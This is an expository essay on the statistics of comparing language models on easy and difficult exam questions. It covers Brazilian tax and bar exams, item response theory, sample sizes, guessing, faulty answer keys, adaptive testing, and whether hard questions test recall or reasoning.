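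The Bayesian method starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely and then updates on the results. It also directly estimates the probability that one model is better than another. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a paired version, but they consider the unpaired one reasonable, and it needs only totals. For the tax auditor exam, the unpaired version gives about a 96% probability that Claude is better on difficult questions of that kind, and roughly 80% that GPT-4o is better on easy ones. The probability that both are true, and the reversal is therefore real, is roughly three in four. These figures don't account for the exam having been picked as the most striking of 20.

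The German medical study by Philipp and colleagues is a good example of how to report results by difficulty. They gave the number of questions in each of their four difficulty bands (1,802, 1,266, 572 and 160) and a Wilson interval for every score. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the interval is 74% to 78% in the easiest band and 39% to 55% in the hardest, four times as wide. They also calculated an interval for the drop between these two bands, 20.5 to 36.8 points, so readers don't have to judge from two separate intervals whether the drop is real. Comparing two models would also require an interval for how much one model's lead over the other changes between the bands.

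### How many difficult questions are enough

An evaluator can work out the number in advance. The calculation needs a significance threshold, usually 5%, and a power, which is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. For an unpaired test with 80% power, the number of questions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' true accuracies. To tell 70% from 60%, this gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 350 difficult questions. A paired test would need about 180 if the correlation between the models' answers were 0.5. The ten bar exams together have 165.

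Detecting a difference between two models in the gap between easy and difficult questions takes more questions. Suppose both models score 90% on easy questions, but one scores 70% on difficult ones and the other 60%. Their gaps are then 20 and 30 points, and an unpaired test needs nearly 500 questions of each kind to detect the difference, far more than any single Brazilian exam has.

With 60 difficult questions, the unpaired test would detect even a true lead of 15 points only about 44% of the time. Small sets also exaggerate the leads that reach significance. At these accuracies, an observed lead must be at least about 16 points to be significant, so a true lead of 8 points could reach significance only if it appeared about twice as large.

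Wang accepts that a few very difficult questions can be worth more than many ordinary ones in one case, when a model solves an important open problem. Nobody objects that the sample size is one, because the chance of solving such a problem by luck is close to zero. Once models solve some problems in a set and fail others, the ordinary statistics apply. On a multiple-choice exam, a model can also get a difficult question right by guessing, so the argument gives no reason to trust a small set of legal questions.

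### Repeated runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. The total variance (the square of the standard error) is therefore a sum of two parts:

total variance = variance from the choice of questions + variance from the model's answers

Averaging several answers to each question reduces only the sampling error that comes from variation in the answers. Wang found that this is usually the larger part of the error in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, the difference between a typical pair of models has to be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test, and 8 in a paired one. Using both pairing and averaging reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

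Miller gives a similar example with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. Under his assumptions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest difference that a paired test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Caparroz and colleagues counted only each model's first answer. Asking the 60 difficult tax auditor questions ten times each would therefore have been a simple way to make the comparison more precise.

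Running 60 questions ten times doesn't reduce sampling error as much as running 600 different questions. If an exam happens to include several topics that one model knows well, repeating it will give that model the same advantage every time. Wang criticises researchers who run a benchmark several times and report only the variation between runs as the error bar, because this leaves out the chance involved in which questions the benchmark includes. That error bar is right only for someone who cares about those exact questions.

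Miller advises against trying to reduce sampling error by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. In his example, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. At zero temperature the model always gives its more likely answer, so every chance above 50% becomes 100% and every chance below 50% becomes 0%. This removes the randomness in the answers but triples the variance from the choice of questions.

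### The cost of a cut-off at 50%

The two Brazilian labels leave out the exact percentage of website users who got each question right, and losing that information matters for small exams. If difficulty follows a bell curve and one model's lead over another changes steadily with it, splitting the questions at the middle keeps only about 64% of the information about that change. Under the same assumptions, the figure is about 63% for the tax auditor exam, where 43% of the questions were difficult, so its 140 questions are about as informative as 88 with exact percentages. More uneven splits lose more information, roughly half on the bar exams, where only about a fifth of the questions were difficult.

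Researchers can avoid the cut-off by using a logistic regression, which estimates how a model's odds of a right answer change as questions get harder. Each model gets its own slope, and the difference between the two slopes replaces the difference of differences. A mixed-effects version adds a term for each question to account for both models having answered it. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* used regressions of this kind for its comparisons, and according to *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026), NIST has introduced them for measuring uncertainty in benchmark scores. For the Brazilian exams, this would require the website's percentage for each question and every model's answer. The regression also assumes that the odds change at a steady rate as difficulty rises, which might be wrong, so plotting accuracy across four or five bands of difficulty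 would be a sensible check.

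## When a larger gap on difficult questions does not mean a separate ability

Suppose a large enough exam confirmed that one model leads another by 3 points on easy questions and by 24 on difficult ones. The percentage scale alone could produce that difference. Item response theory (IRT) shows why, even in its simplest version, where the chance of a right answer depends only on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. For two models with abilities of 2 and 1, it gives these accuracies:

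| Difficulty | Ability 2 | Ability 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98% | 95% | 3 points |
| 0 | 88% | 73% | 15 points |
| 1.5 | 62% | 38% | 24 points |
| 3 | 27% | 12% | 15 points |
| 5 | 5% | 2% | 3 points |

The first model is ahead by one unit of ability in every row. The gap in accuracy is small on the easiest questions because both models get nearly all of them right, and small on the hardest because both get nearly all of them wrong. It is widest at a difficulty of 1.5, halfway between the two abilities. The gap can therefore widen as questions get harder even when the models differ in only one ability.

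Comparing the two models' odds of a right answer in each group is a rough check that removes this distortion. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and in this version of IRT, one extra unit of ability multiplies them by about 2.7 at every difficulty. On the ten Brazilian bar exams combined, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 1.3 points on the easy questions and 2.4 on the difficult ones. But its odds were 1.11 times GPT-4o's on the easy questions and 1.14 times on the difficult ones, about what a single small difference in ability would produce.

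Other widening gaps are harder to explain with a single ability. On the engineering-drawing test LED-BENCH, GPT-5.6 Luna's odds of answering correctly were 1.05 times Gemini-3.5 Flash's on Medium questions and 1.53 times on Hard ones. A single ability could explain this only if the Hard questions separated strong models from weak ones roughly nine times as sharply as the Medium ones, which is hard to believe. Chance or a second difference between the models is a more likely explanation.

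The format of a question can widen a gap too. Some questions on Japan's bar exam require judging each of four or five statements true or false, and one mistake loses all the points for the question. In *XLaw-JP-27B*, Shin (2026) tested a small model built for Japanese law. It earned 33% of the points on these questions and 86% on questions that require picking the correct pair of statements. If two models judge single statements correctly 95% and 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will get all five statements right 77% and 59% of the time. The gap grows from 5 points to 18, although the models do the same thing in both cases.

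### Why a reversal is more informative

In a one-ability model, including the one-, two- and three-parameter versions of item response theory (IRT), a more able test-taker has a better chance on every question, provided every question has positive discrimination. If one language model does better on the easy questions and another does better on the difficult ones, and chance has been ruled out, a single ability cannot explain both results. Such a reversal is therefore stronger evidence of a second difference than a widening gap is.

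Another advantage of a reversal is that it appears whether one compares the models' scores in points or their mistakes as a ratio. The relative size of two leads can depend on that choice. On the tax auditor exam, GPT-4o led by 3.75 points on the easy questions and Claude led by 15 on the difficult ones, so in points Claude's lead was four times as large. But Claude got 8 easy questions wrong to GPT-4o's 5, and GPT-4o got 23 difficult ones wrong to Claude's 14. In each group the weaker model made about 60% more mistakes than the stronger one, so by that measure the two leads were about equal.

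A second ability in this statistical sense can be anything on which the models differ, such as reasoning over many steps, knowledge of accounting, or a habit of choosing option A.

### Reversals by task and by answer letter

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, examined the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard. OpenBuddy and Smaug, two models descended from Llama 3, got 3,743 and 3,736 questions right. OpenBuddy did better on questions about the order of adjectives, and Smaug did better on logical deduction about three objects. If a difficulty split put most of one task in the easy group and most of the other in the difficult group, one model would do better on the easy questions and the other on the difficult ones, but the cause would be the kind of task.

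Another pair, two variants of Mistral 7B, differed by 17 correct answers overall. On 250 questions about humorous misspellings of names, they got 109 and 113 right. The first variant was about 30 percentage points more accurate when the correct option was A, and the second was about 35 points more accurate when it was C.

The most extreme case is Web of Lies, a set of 250 yes-or-no questions. BgGPT correctly answered all 122 questions whose answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No". Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. Their scores of 49% and 51% make the two models look as if they have the same modest ability. The records contain only whether each answer was right, but the results are what we would expect if BgGPT had always answered "Yes" and Hebrew-Gemma had always answered "No".

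The method Luo and colleagues used, the latent space item response model (LSIRM), adds a map to one-parameter IRT. Every model and every question gets a position on the map, and the formula becomes

log-odds of a right answer = model's overall level + question's easiness − distance between them

A program finds the levels and positions that best fit the results, with a penalty to keep the estimates from becoming extreme. Two models with the same overall level can be close to different questions, so which model does better can change from one question to another. Within a task, questions with the same correct answer were often near each other on the map, especially yes-or-no questions.

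Luo and colleagues then added a term for how much better or worse each model does when a particular answer is correct. This let them calculate each model's score with and without the part linked to the correct answer. Phi, a small model, got 3,253 questions right, and DeepSeek, a much larger one, got 3,239, but on 2,158 questions only one of the two was right. Leaving out the part linked to the correct answer moved Phi from 396th place to 814th and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th. Half of the models moved at least 61 places, but the median move was only 22 places in a version that let the effect of each answer differ from task to task.

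The new ranking is not necessarily better. In a separate test of 18 models, Luo and colleagues compared scoring by how probable a model finds each option's letter with scoring by how probable it finds the option's full text. Letter-based scores grouped questions more strongly by the letter of the correct answer. But statistically removing this effect lowered the correlation between the letter-based and full-text rankings from 0.98 to 0.88 among 17 of the models.

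Caparroz and colleagues took the chosen letter from a written reply, and stronger models may have weaker preferences for particular letters, so the effect is probably smaller for Claude and GPT-4o. Still, the correct answers to a bar exam's 10 to 26 difficult questions will seldom be spread evenly across the letters. Shuffling the options and asking the questions again would show whether letters matter. Comparing the two models separately on the difficult accounting questions and the difficult law questions could test whether subject matters. If Claude led in only one subject, its lead would not show a general ability to answer difficult questions.

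### Guessing

With five options, blind guessing gets 20% of the hardest questions right, which by itself tends to narrow the gaps between models on difficult questions. At a difficulty of 1.5, the two models with abilities of 2 and 1 would score 70% and 50%, a gap of 20 points instead of the 24 they would have without guessing. At a difficulty of 5, they would score 24% and 21%.

The usual correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly among all the options. If p is the score and c is the floor, then

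corrected score = (p − c) / (1 − c)

On the difficult tax auditor questions, correcting for guessing lowers Claude's score from 77% to 71% and GPT-4o's from 62% to 52%, so Claude's lead grows from 15 points to nearly 19. GPT-4o's lead on the easy questions grows by the same factor, 1.25, so the break-even share of difficult questions stays at 20%. When every question has the same number of options, the correction can't change which model leads or create a reversal. It matters when the number of options differs, because 60% is a better result with five options than with four.

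The assumption of blind guessing is often wrong. A model that can rule out three of five options has an even chance on the other two, so it will guess right more often than the one time in five that the correction assumes. Tempting wrong options can also push a model's score below one in five. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered one of 18 difficult questions correctly on the first ENAM, which becomes −18% after the correction and so can't be the share of answers it knew.

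On questions with two possible answers, a model can also score well on one kind of case simply by favouring one answer. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models notice when a citation in a legal brief does not support the point. GPT-4o caught 80% of the hard cases and Claude Opus 4.6 caught 54%, but GPT-4o also wrongly flagged 51% of the sound citations, against 5% for Claude. GPT-4o did better on the hard cases mainly because it flagged more citations overall. A different prompt led every model to catch more of the hard cases and raise more false alarms.

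### Ceilings

The easy questions in the same test were too easy to separate the models well. The models caught between 52% and 83% of the hard cases but between 93% and 100% of the easy ones, so no lead on the easy cases could be larger than 7 points. GPT-5 caught every easy case, so its score does not show whether it was barely good enough for them or far better than it needed to be. When two models both score near 100% on the easy questions, a larger gap on the difficult ones is almost guaranteed and is only weak evidence that they differ in a separate ability.

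Marking the same answers more or less strictly can also change the gap between two models. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), graders check answers to legal research questions against weighted criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 meets 85% of the criteria by weight, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview meets 75%. If an answer counts only when it meets every criterion, their scores are 43% and 21%. The lead grows from 10 points to 22 on the same questions and answers.

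### Wrong answer keys

If a question's answer key is wrong, people and models that answer correctly get no credit. The question then looks difficult, whether difficulty is judged by people's results or by models'. Sets of difficult questions may therefore contain a larger share of faulty ones.

The best measurements come from images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, that people had relabelled from scratch. About 11% of the original labels were wrong. The share was 28% among images that one older program got wrong, and 61% among images that all 66 programs in the main group got wrong. Only 11% of the images in this last group were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind a builder of hard tests would want.

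A simple formula describes the effect:

error rate in the subset = (error rate overall × share of faulty questions kept) / share of all questions kept

Suppose 3% of an exam's questions have a wrong answer key, 20% of its questions count as difficult, and 80% of the questions with wrong keys are difficult. Then 0.03 × 0.8 / 0.2, or 12%, of the difficult questions have a wrong key.

Wrong labels are not always concentrated in hard sets. Guo found that about 10% of the labels were wrong in ImageNet-A, a hard set whose makers had people check the images after programs misclassified them. That rate is no higher than in ImageNet as a whole. Correcting labels also does not always change scores much. In part of ImageNet-Hard, about a third of the images had no correct label among the accepted answers, but rescoring changed the best model's accuracy by only one point, and none of the top ten models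 moved more than two places.

Researchers have found the same tendency in text questions, but have measured it less thoroughly. MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) matched 5,984 of its questions to an earlier check of the answer keys, which had flagged 374 (6%) as faulty. The flagged questions had an average difficulty for models of 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the rest. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a review of every multiple-choice question in its statistics exams that at most one model answered correctly. Researchers found two wrong keys, both in one high-school exam, while other questions were really difficult or depended on a picture.

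*From Small to Large* (2026) lists 107 medical questions that all twelve models missed. One refers to a figure that is not in the dataset, and another has a garbled correct option. On both, the models agreed with one another but not with the key, which makes a fault more likely than if their answers had been spread across the options. No clinician has reviewed the 107 questions, so nobody knows how many are faulty. In *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean study, human reviewers attributed 342 of 5,808 model mistakes on three tests (about 6%) to defective questions. That is far below Guo's 61%, but *KLEAR*'s figure covers all mistakes, not just those on questions that every model missed.

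Wrong keys would usually shrink a good model's lead. On a question with a wrong key, a model scores only by choosing the wrong answer given in the key, and weaker models make more mistakes. If a tenth of the keys were wrong, and mistakes were spread evenly over the other four options, the lead between the two models that score 62% and 38% on difficult questions would fall from 24 points to 21. Four fifths of the keys would have to be wrong before the lead disappeared, or half if every mistake fell on the option in the key. Wrong keys are therefore a poor explanation for a large reversal like the one on the tax auditor exam, unless one model had memorised the official key.

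### Annulled questions and changes in the law

Legal exams are unusual in that candidates can contest the answer key and examiners can annul a question. The keys of official exams are therefore probably more reliable than those of tests that researchers generate. For *LegalBench.PT*, Canaverde, Pires and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to turn Portuguese law exams into 4,723 short questions. A lawyer checked 33 of them and found four wrong answers in the key.

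Every model got credit for the two annulled questions on the tax auditor exam. If both were in the difficult group, leaving them out would change Claude's score from 46 out of 60 to 44 out of 58, and GPT-4o's from 37 out of 60 to 35 out of 58. Claude's lead would grow from 15.0 to 15.5 percentage points.

Changes in the law are harder to deal with because an answer key that was right on the day of the exam can become wrong later. A model that answers correctly under the current law then loses a point. Canaverde and colleagues removed questions that cite articles by number, partly because articles change and some questions gave no date. *NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai benchmark, makes the version of the law in force part of the test.

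Giving a model access to statutes can make this worse. Shin supplied models with the current text of Japanese laws, even for exams from 2019. If a rule had changed since then, a model that followed the current text would be marked wrong under the old key. Shin does not report how often this happened. For the Brazilian exams, someone could check the difficult questions on which Claude and GPT-4o gave the same answer and were both marked wrong, since those are the most likely to have a wrong or outdated key.

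### Where leading models stand on legal exams

The best models now score close to full marks on multiple-choice legal exams. On the multiple-choice part of Japan's bar exam, Claude Opus 5.5 got 173 of 175 points on the 2024 paper and 171 on the 2026 one, according to Shin. Human examinees in 2026 averaged 118, and the pass mark was 99. The best models lose too few points for a useful comparison between easy and difficult questions. Smaller models' scores still vary. Shin's own model, which runs on a single graphics card, got 130 points in 2026. Over the 2024 and 2026 papers, it earned 87% of the points in civil law but only 49% in constitutional law, where the answers often depend on court decisions.

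Descrybe, a company that sells a legal AI system, reports slightly older American results in *AI built for law outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (2026). It tested four systems on 200 practice questions for the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. ChatGPT 5.2 got 187 right, Gemini 3 Pro 184, Claude Opus 4.5 177, and Descrybe's own system all 200. The questions may have been in the training data of any of the four.

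The three general models missed 40 different questions in total. Two or more models missed 11 of these, and all three missed only one. Descrybe calls the errors "largely unpredictable and non-overlapping". If the errors had been independent, two or more models would have missed about four questions, so some questions were harder for the models in general. But a difficult subset of 11 questions would be far too small for any comparison, and only one model missed each of the other 29.

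LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks based on American law, also barely separates the leading models now. In October 2026, the top 11 models on Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) leaderboard scored between 86.9% and 88.6%, and one of them dated from December 2025. A plateau like this could mean that the remaining questions are really difficult or that many have doubtful answer keys, but the scores can't show which.

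Models still differ clearly on longer tasks. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) compared ten large models on several kinds of legal work. Their scores ranged from 77% to 84% on LegalBench, but from 56% to 87% on the Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark, where models carry out legal tasks as agents. The model with the highest LegalBench score had the lowest score on the agent tasks, while DeepSeek v4 Pro came last on LegalBench and scored 83% on the agent tasks. This reversal is much larger than the one on the tax auditor exam, and it is between two kinds of work.

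Written exams also leave room at the top:

| Exam | Leading results | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| German public law opinions | Claude Opus 5: 76 of 100; Gemini 3.7 Flash: 67 | Best open model: 44 |
| Thai bar essays | Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro: 20 of 30 | Pass mark: 15 |
| Taiwanese written exams | Five models reached the bar threshold | None reached the one for judges and prosecutors |

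The German results are from *GPBam* (2026), in which three judges scored opinions on 81 cases. The Thai results are from *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), which counts two of eight models as passing, although the score of 16 it reports for GPT-5.4 Pro is also above the pass mark. The Taiwanese results are from *TW-LegalBench*, in which the gaps between models were much wider on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones. Qwen3-235B correctly answered more than twice as many open-ended questions as GPT-4o.

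An older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, shows the same contrast on Indian exams. According to *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), it beat the top human scores on all four multiple-choice exams, but all five graders gave the human answers a higher total on three written papers of another exam. Written papers also test structure and completeness, so these gaps don't isolate reasoning either. But for someone choosing between current models for legal work, written and research tasks are more useful than the hardest multiple-choice questions.

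### Adaptive testing

Evaluators can use difficulty without dividing questions into easy and difficult groups. In an adaptive test, a computer picks each question to suit the test-taker, as some exams for people already do. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to language models. It used the results of 102 models to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones. When a new model takes the test, the program estimates its ability after each answer and picks the question expected to improve that estimate most. The score is the estimated ability after a set number of questions.

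To choose the next question, the program calculates

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

where a is the question's discrimination and P is the model's estimated chance of getting it right. Information is greatest when P is 50%, so a right answer usually leads to a harder question and a wrong answer to an easier one. For a model with an ability of 1.5, a question at difficulty 1.5 gives about nine times as much information as an equally discriminating one at −2, which the model would almost certainly get right.

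Hofmann and colleagues tested the adaptive method on six models at many points during their training, using six benchmarks. They checked how well a model's score on one benchmark predicted its rank on another meant to test the same ability. With ten questions, the predicted rank was wrong by 20 places on average when the questions were random and scored by plain accuracy, and by 10 with the adaptive method. About 60% of that improvement came from scoring with item response theory (IRT) and the rest from choosing the questions. With 500 questions, the adaptive method reduced the average error only from 9.1 places to 8.3.

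The adaptive method also beat fixed hard subsets of the same size. Its average error was 8.3 places, compared with 14.5 for a set of 1,848 hard MMLU questions. On a fixed hard subset, a weak model has to guess at most of the questions. Such a subset may also include questions with wrong answer keys. The adaptive method tends to avoid these because they usually don't separate strong models from weak ones well. In 100 questions from MMLU, random selection included 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, and adaptive selection included 0.01.

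The method delays the ceiling but doesn't remove it. If none of the 102 models solved a question, the program can't estimate its difficulty and gives it the same maximum value as every other unsolved question. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimates regularly with results from newer models. A single Brazilian exam, with 14 models and at most 140 questions, would be a weak basis for such estimates.

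Adaptive testing also gives each model one ability score per benchmark. This helps when one ability explains the results, because a widening gap then no longer looks like a second skill. But if Claude really was better on difficult tax questions and GPT-4o on easy ones, a single score would not show the reversal, just as the average does not.

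## Whether difficult questions test reasoning or recall

The Brazilian difficulty labels don't show whether people got a question wrong because they didn't know the rule or because they made a mistake applying it. Interpreting Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead on the difficult tax auditor questions as better reasoning assumes that those questions were difficult mainly because of the steps they required.

Knowledge and reasoning depth can vary separately, as these four invented questions show:

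| | One step | Several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Common rule | Which court has the final say on whether a federal law is constitutional? | A widow dies without a will, leaving 150,000 reais and debts of 30,000. Two of her three children are alive. The third died before her and left two sons. How much does each grandson inherit? |
| Obscure rule | Within how many days must a bonded warehouse report damaged goods to customs? | An importer re-exports 40% of a shipment worth 200,000 reais, eight months after its duty suspension ended. How much duty and penalty does it owe? |

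The inheritance question needs only rules that law students learn early: debts come first, children share equally, and grandchildren take a dead parent's share. The candidate subtracts 30,000, divides by three and then by two, and gets 20,000 reais. The warehouse question takes one step, but only someone who has come across the regulation can answer it.

These two questions can have the same human error rate. Suppose a quarter of candidates know the warehouse rule and the rest guess among five options. Then 25% + (75% × 20%), or 40%, get it right. Now suppose everybody knows the inheritance rules but has a 63% chance of getting each of the three steps right. About 25% get all three right (0.63³), and if the others choose the right option a fifth of the time, the total is again 40%. Both questions would count as "difficult" under Caparroz and colleagues' rule.

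Models can fail for the same two reasons. Suppose model D knows 60% of the obscure rules and gets each reasoning step right 75% of the time, while model E knows 30% of the rules and gets each step right 93% of the time. With the same allowance for guessing, D leads by 68% to 44% on questions like the warehouse one, and E leads by 84% to 54% on questions like the inheritance one. By the break-even formula, if fewer than 44% of the difficult questions are like the inheritance one, D scores higher on them overall, and anyone who took that score as a measure of reasoning would wrongly conclude that D reasons better.

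Examiners can make recall questions as hard as they like by asking about rarer rules, but developers sometimes order tasks as if recall were always the easy part. *LegalOne* (2026) describes a family of Chinese legal models whose makers trained them on five tasks "arranged from easy to hard", from completing the text of statutes to drafting legal documents. That order may be sensible for training.

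### Lawyers and laypeople on the Chinese judicial exam

*JEC-QA*, a Chinese dataset, divides real questions in a similar way. Zhong, Xiao and colleagues (2019) collected its 26,365 questions from China's national judicial exam and from practice websites. They separated "knowledge-driven" questions, which are about the meaning of a legal concept, from "case-analysis" questions, which describe a situation. By their count, 66% of the case-analysis questions needed several steps of logical reasoning, compared with 8% of the knowledge-driven ones.

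Legal professionals got 85% of the case-analysis questions and 77% of the knowledge-driven ones right, while people without legal experience got 58% and 71%. If depth were the main source of difficulty, the case-analysis questions should have been harder for both groups. A difficulty label based on human error rates would therefore depend on who answered the questions. The users of a Brazilian practice website are probably somewhere between these two groups.

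However, the samples were small. The percentages are consistent with 143 answers from professionals and 95 from the others, and the difference between the two groups' patterns is only 1.7 standard errors.

Everyone in this test could read passages that a search program had picked from a textbook and statutes. The program found all the relevant passages for 60% of the knowledge-driven questions but only 39% of the case-analysis questions. Zhong and colleagues think laypeople did so much worse than professionals on the cases because professionals could supply a missing rule from memory. If they are right, laypeople struggled even with the questions that needed the most reasoning partly because they lacked knowledge.

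One of their examples of a many-step question also depends on a small rule. Bob steals property and kills a witness on his sixteenth birthday. According to the passages supplied with the question, people under 16 can't be guilty of theft or robbery, and a person legally turns a year older the day after their birthday. Bob therefore counts as 15 and is guilty only of homicide. A candidate who doesn't know how the law counts birthdays will probably get this wrong, however well they reason.

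### Weak subjects in the Brazilian exams

Caparroz and colleagues report that models had the most trouble with case law, regulations and regional laws in tax, labour and criminal law. Text about a state's regulations is much rarer than text about the constitution, which suggests that the models lacked the relevant knowledge. *TW-LegalBench* reports a similar result from Taiwan, where some models trained mainly on Chinese text beat larger general ones. Breeze, for example, has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and did better than OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has about 20 billion.

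In several Brazilian questions, nearly all the models chose the same wrong option. Caparroz and colleagues conclude from this that most of the models had learned from the same inadequate data. Errors in a long calculation would usually lead to a wider spread of wrong answers, unless the examiners had written an option to match a common error. But if the answer key were faulty or outdated, models that chose the correct option would also appear to share an error.

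On the tax auditor exam, the models were weak in accounting and public finance, for different reasons. The accounting questions were long, and each calculation depended on the one before, which explains at least part of their difficulty. The public finance questions depended on the details of Brazilian legislation. Caparroz and colleagues don't report a score for either subject. The exam had eight questions on accounting and six on economics and public finance together, so at least 46 of the 60 difficult questions came from other subjects.

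Newer models show a similar mixture on *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from 340 law exams. On its questions with 16 options, the two best models, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, both scored about 52%. All the models did worse on questions about Swiss law and questions from courses taught in German, which suggests gaps in local knowledge or language. When a question had five statements to judge instead of four, ordinary models did worse, but the scores of reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) changed little.

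All the models also did much worse when the question was phrased negatively, and the reasoning models' accuracy fell most. Negative phrasing requires no rarer knowledge and adds little reasoning depth, so some questions are difficult for reasons that the two-by-two table doesn't cover.

### o1-mini on the tax auditor exam

One of the 14 models in the Brazilian study, o1-mini, allows a more direct test because OpenAI built it to reason well without knowing much. OpenAI (2024) presented it as a cheap model for tasks that "require reasoning without broad world knowledge". It scored 90% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 60% for GPT-4o, but 85% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, compared with 89% for GPT-4o. OpenAI said its factual knowledge outside science and technology was comparable to that of small models such as GPT-4o mini.

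On the tax auditor exam, o1-mini got 69 of the 80 morning questions right, second only to Claude, which got 70. The two models tied on the difficult morning questions, with 25 out of 34 (74%). In the afternoon, o1-mini got 31 out of 60, and only two models did worse.

| Questions | Number | o1-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning, easy | 46 | 44 (96%) | 44 (96%) |
| Morning, difficult | 34 | 25 (74%) | 22 (65%) |
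| Afternoon, easy | 34 | 19 (56%) | 31 (91%) |
| Afternoon, difficult | 26 | 12 (46%) | 15 (58%) |

The two sessions covered different subjects. The exam notice, Receita Federal's *Edital Nº 1/2022* (2022), lists the morning subjects as Portuguese, English, logic and mathematics, statistics, economics and public finance, general and public administration, auditing, accounting, and working with data. Of the 60 afternoon questions, 52 were on administrative, constitutional, social security and tax law or on tax and customs legislation, and the other eight were on international trade.

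o1-mini did very well in the morning session, but its accuracy fell by 35 percentage points in the later session, which tested law. The other 13 models lost 10 points on average. The Portuguese language can't explain the fall, because the morning session was also in Portuguese, apart from the English questions. o1-mini was also weak on the purely legal exams. It got 61% right over the ten bar exams, compared with 83% for GPT-4o, and it came last on the first ENAM.

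o1-mini's accuracy fell more on the easy questions (by 40 points) than on the difficult ones (by 28). If the afternoon questions had been hard for o1-mini because they required long chains of reasoning, it should have had the least trouble with those that most people got right. Missing knowledge of Brazilian law is a much better explanation.

Other explanations are possible. OpenAI trained o1-mini to reason about mathematics, science and code, and that skill may not carry over fully to legal argument. The morning session also tested some legal knowledge. Receita Federal's *1ª Retificação do Edital Nº 1/2022* (2022), an amendment to the exam notice, quotes a syllabus that includes procurement laws under public administration and the law on bank secrecy under auditing.

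Over the whole exam, o1-mini and GPT-4o each got 37 of the 60 difficult questions right. The table shows that o1-mini got three more right than GPT-4o in the morning and three fewer in the afternoon, a difference that a single score for difficult questions leaves out.

Claude led GPT-4o by nine questions on the difficult group, and six of those nine came from the afternoon, when knowledge of Brazilian law seems to have mattered most. Better knowledge is therefore a likelier explanation for the lead than better reasoning. But if Claude simply knew more Brazilian law, it should also have led on the easy afternoon questions, where GPT-4o won 31 to 27. Claude may have known more of the obscure rules and fewer of the common ones, which would be strange, or luck may have produced part of the pattern.

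### Predicting difficulty from the text of a question

Far more data exists for MMLU, which has 57 subjects. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain estimated the difficulty of all 14,042 questions from the answers of 1,000 open models, using two-parameter item response theory (IRT). When they randomly split the models in half and repeated the estimates for each half, the two sets of difficulties had a correlation of 0.99. They could therefore be confident about which questions were difficult for these models, and they tried to find out why.

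They described each question by nine features that a program can calculate from its wording. Two of these are meant to capture reasoning. The program finds words and symbols that signal an operation and gives each a weight. For example, "and" counts as 1 and a causal condition as 4. A question's "depth" is the largest total weight along any chain of linked words. The other features include the share of words that belong to names, the rarity of the vocabulary and the amount of negation.

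Together, the nine features explained 3.6% of the variation in difficulty. Someone who used them to predict how difficult a question was would make errors less than 2% smaller, on average, than someone who always predicted the mean. Other predictors did better when Paquin and Jain tested each on questions it had not been fitted to:

| Predictor | Variation in difficulty explained |
|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.6% |
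| The nine features | 3.3% |
| A language program that reads the question and its options | 12.7% |
| The subject alone | 13.5% |
| The language program and the subject | 16.0% |

Paquin and Jain treat the 12.7% as a ceiling and write that no method can recover most of the difficulty from the text. That claim is too strong, since they tried only one fairly small language model, and a more capable one might predict more. Still, wording was a poor guide to difficulty, and knowing the subject was about four times as useful as the nine features.

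This low figure doesn't show that difficult questions test recall, because a question's wording may not reveal either an obscure rule or long reasoning. The warehouse question is short and plainly worded, and nothing in its text shows how rarely people write about the rule it tests. The inheritance question takes three calculations but contains no word such as "if" or "because".

The depth measure also performs poorly on datasets where it can be checked. After allowing for question length, Paquin and Jain found that its correlation with the number of calculation steps was only 0.16 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. With the same adjustment, it did not track the difficulty levels that people had assigned to the competition problems in MATH.

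### Science subjects as a stand-in for reasoning

Paquin and Jain nevertheless conclude that MMLU's total score "primarily evaluates a model's factual retrieval capacity rather than its reasoning ability". They base this mainly on a comparison between subjects. MMLU's designers classed 19 subjects, with 3,153 questions, as STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Paquin and Jain assume that the STEM subjects generally need more reasoning and that the other 38, with 10,889 questions, depend more on facts. Those 38 subjects make up 78% of the test, so they largely determine the total score.

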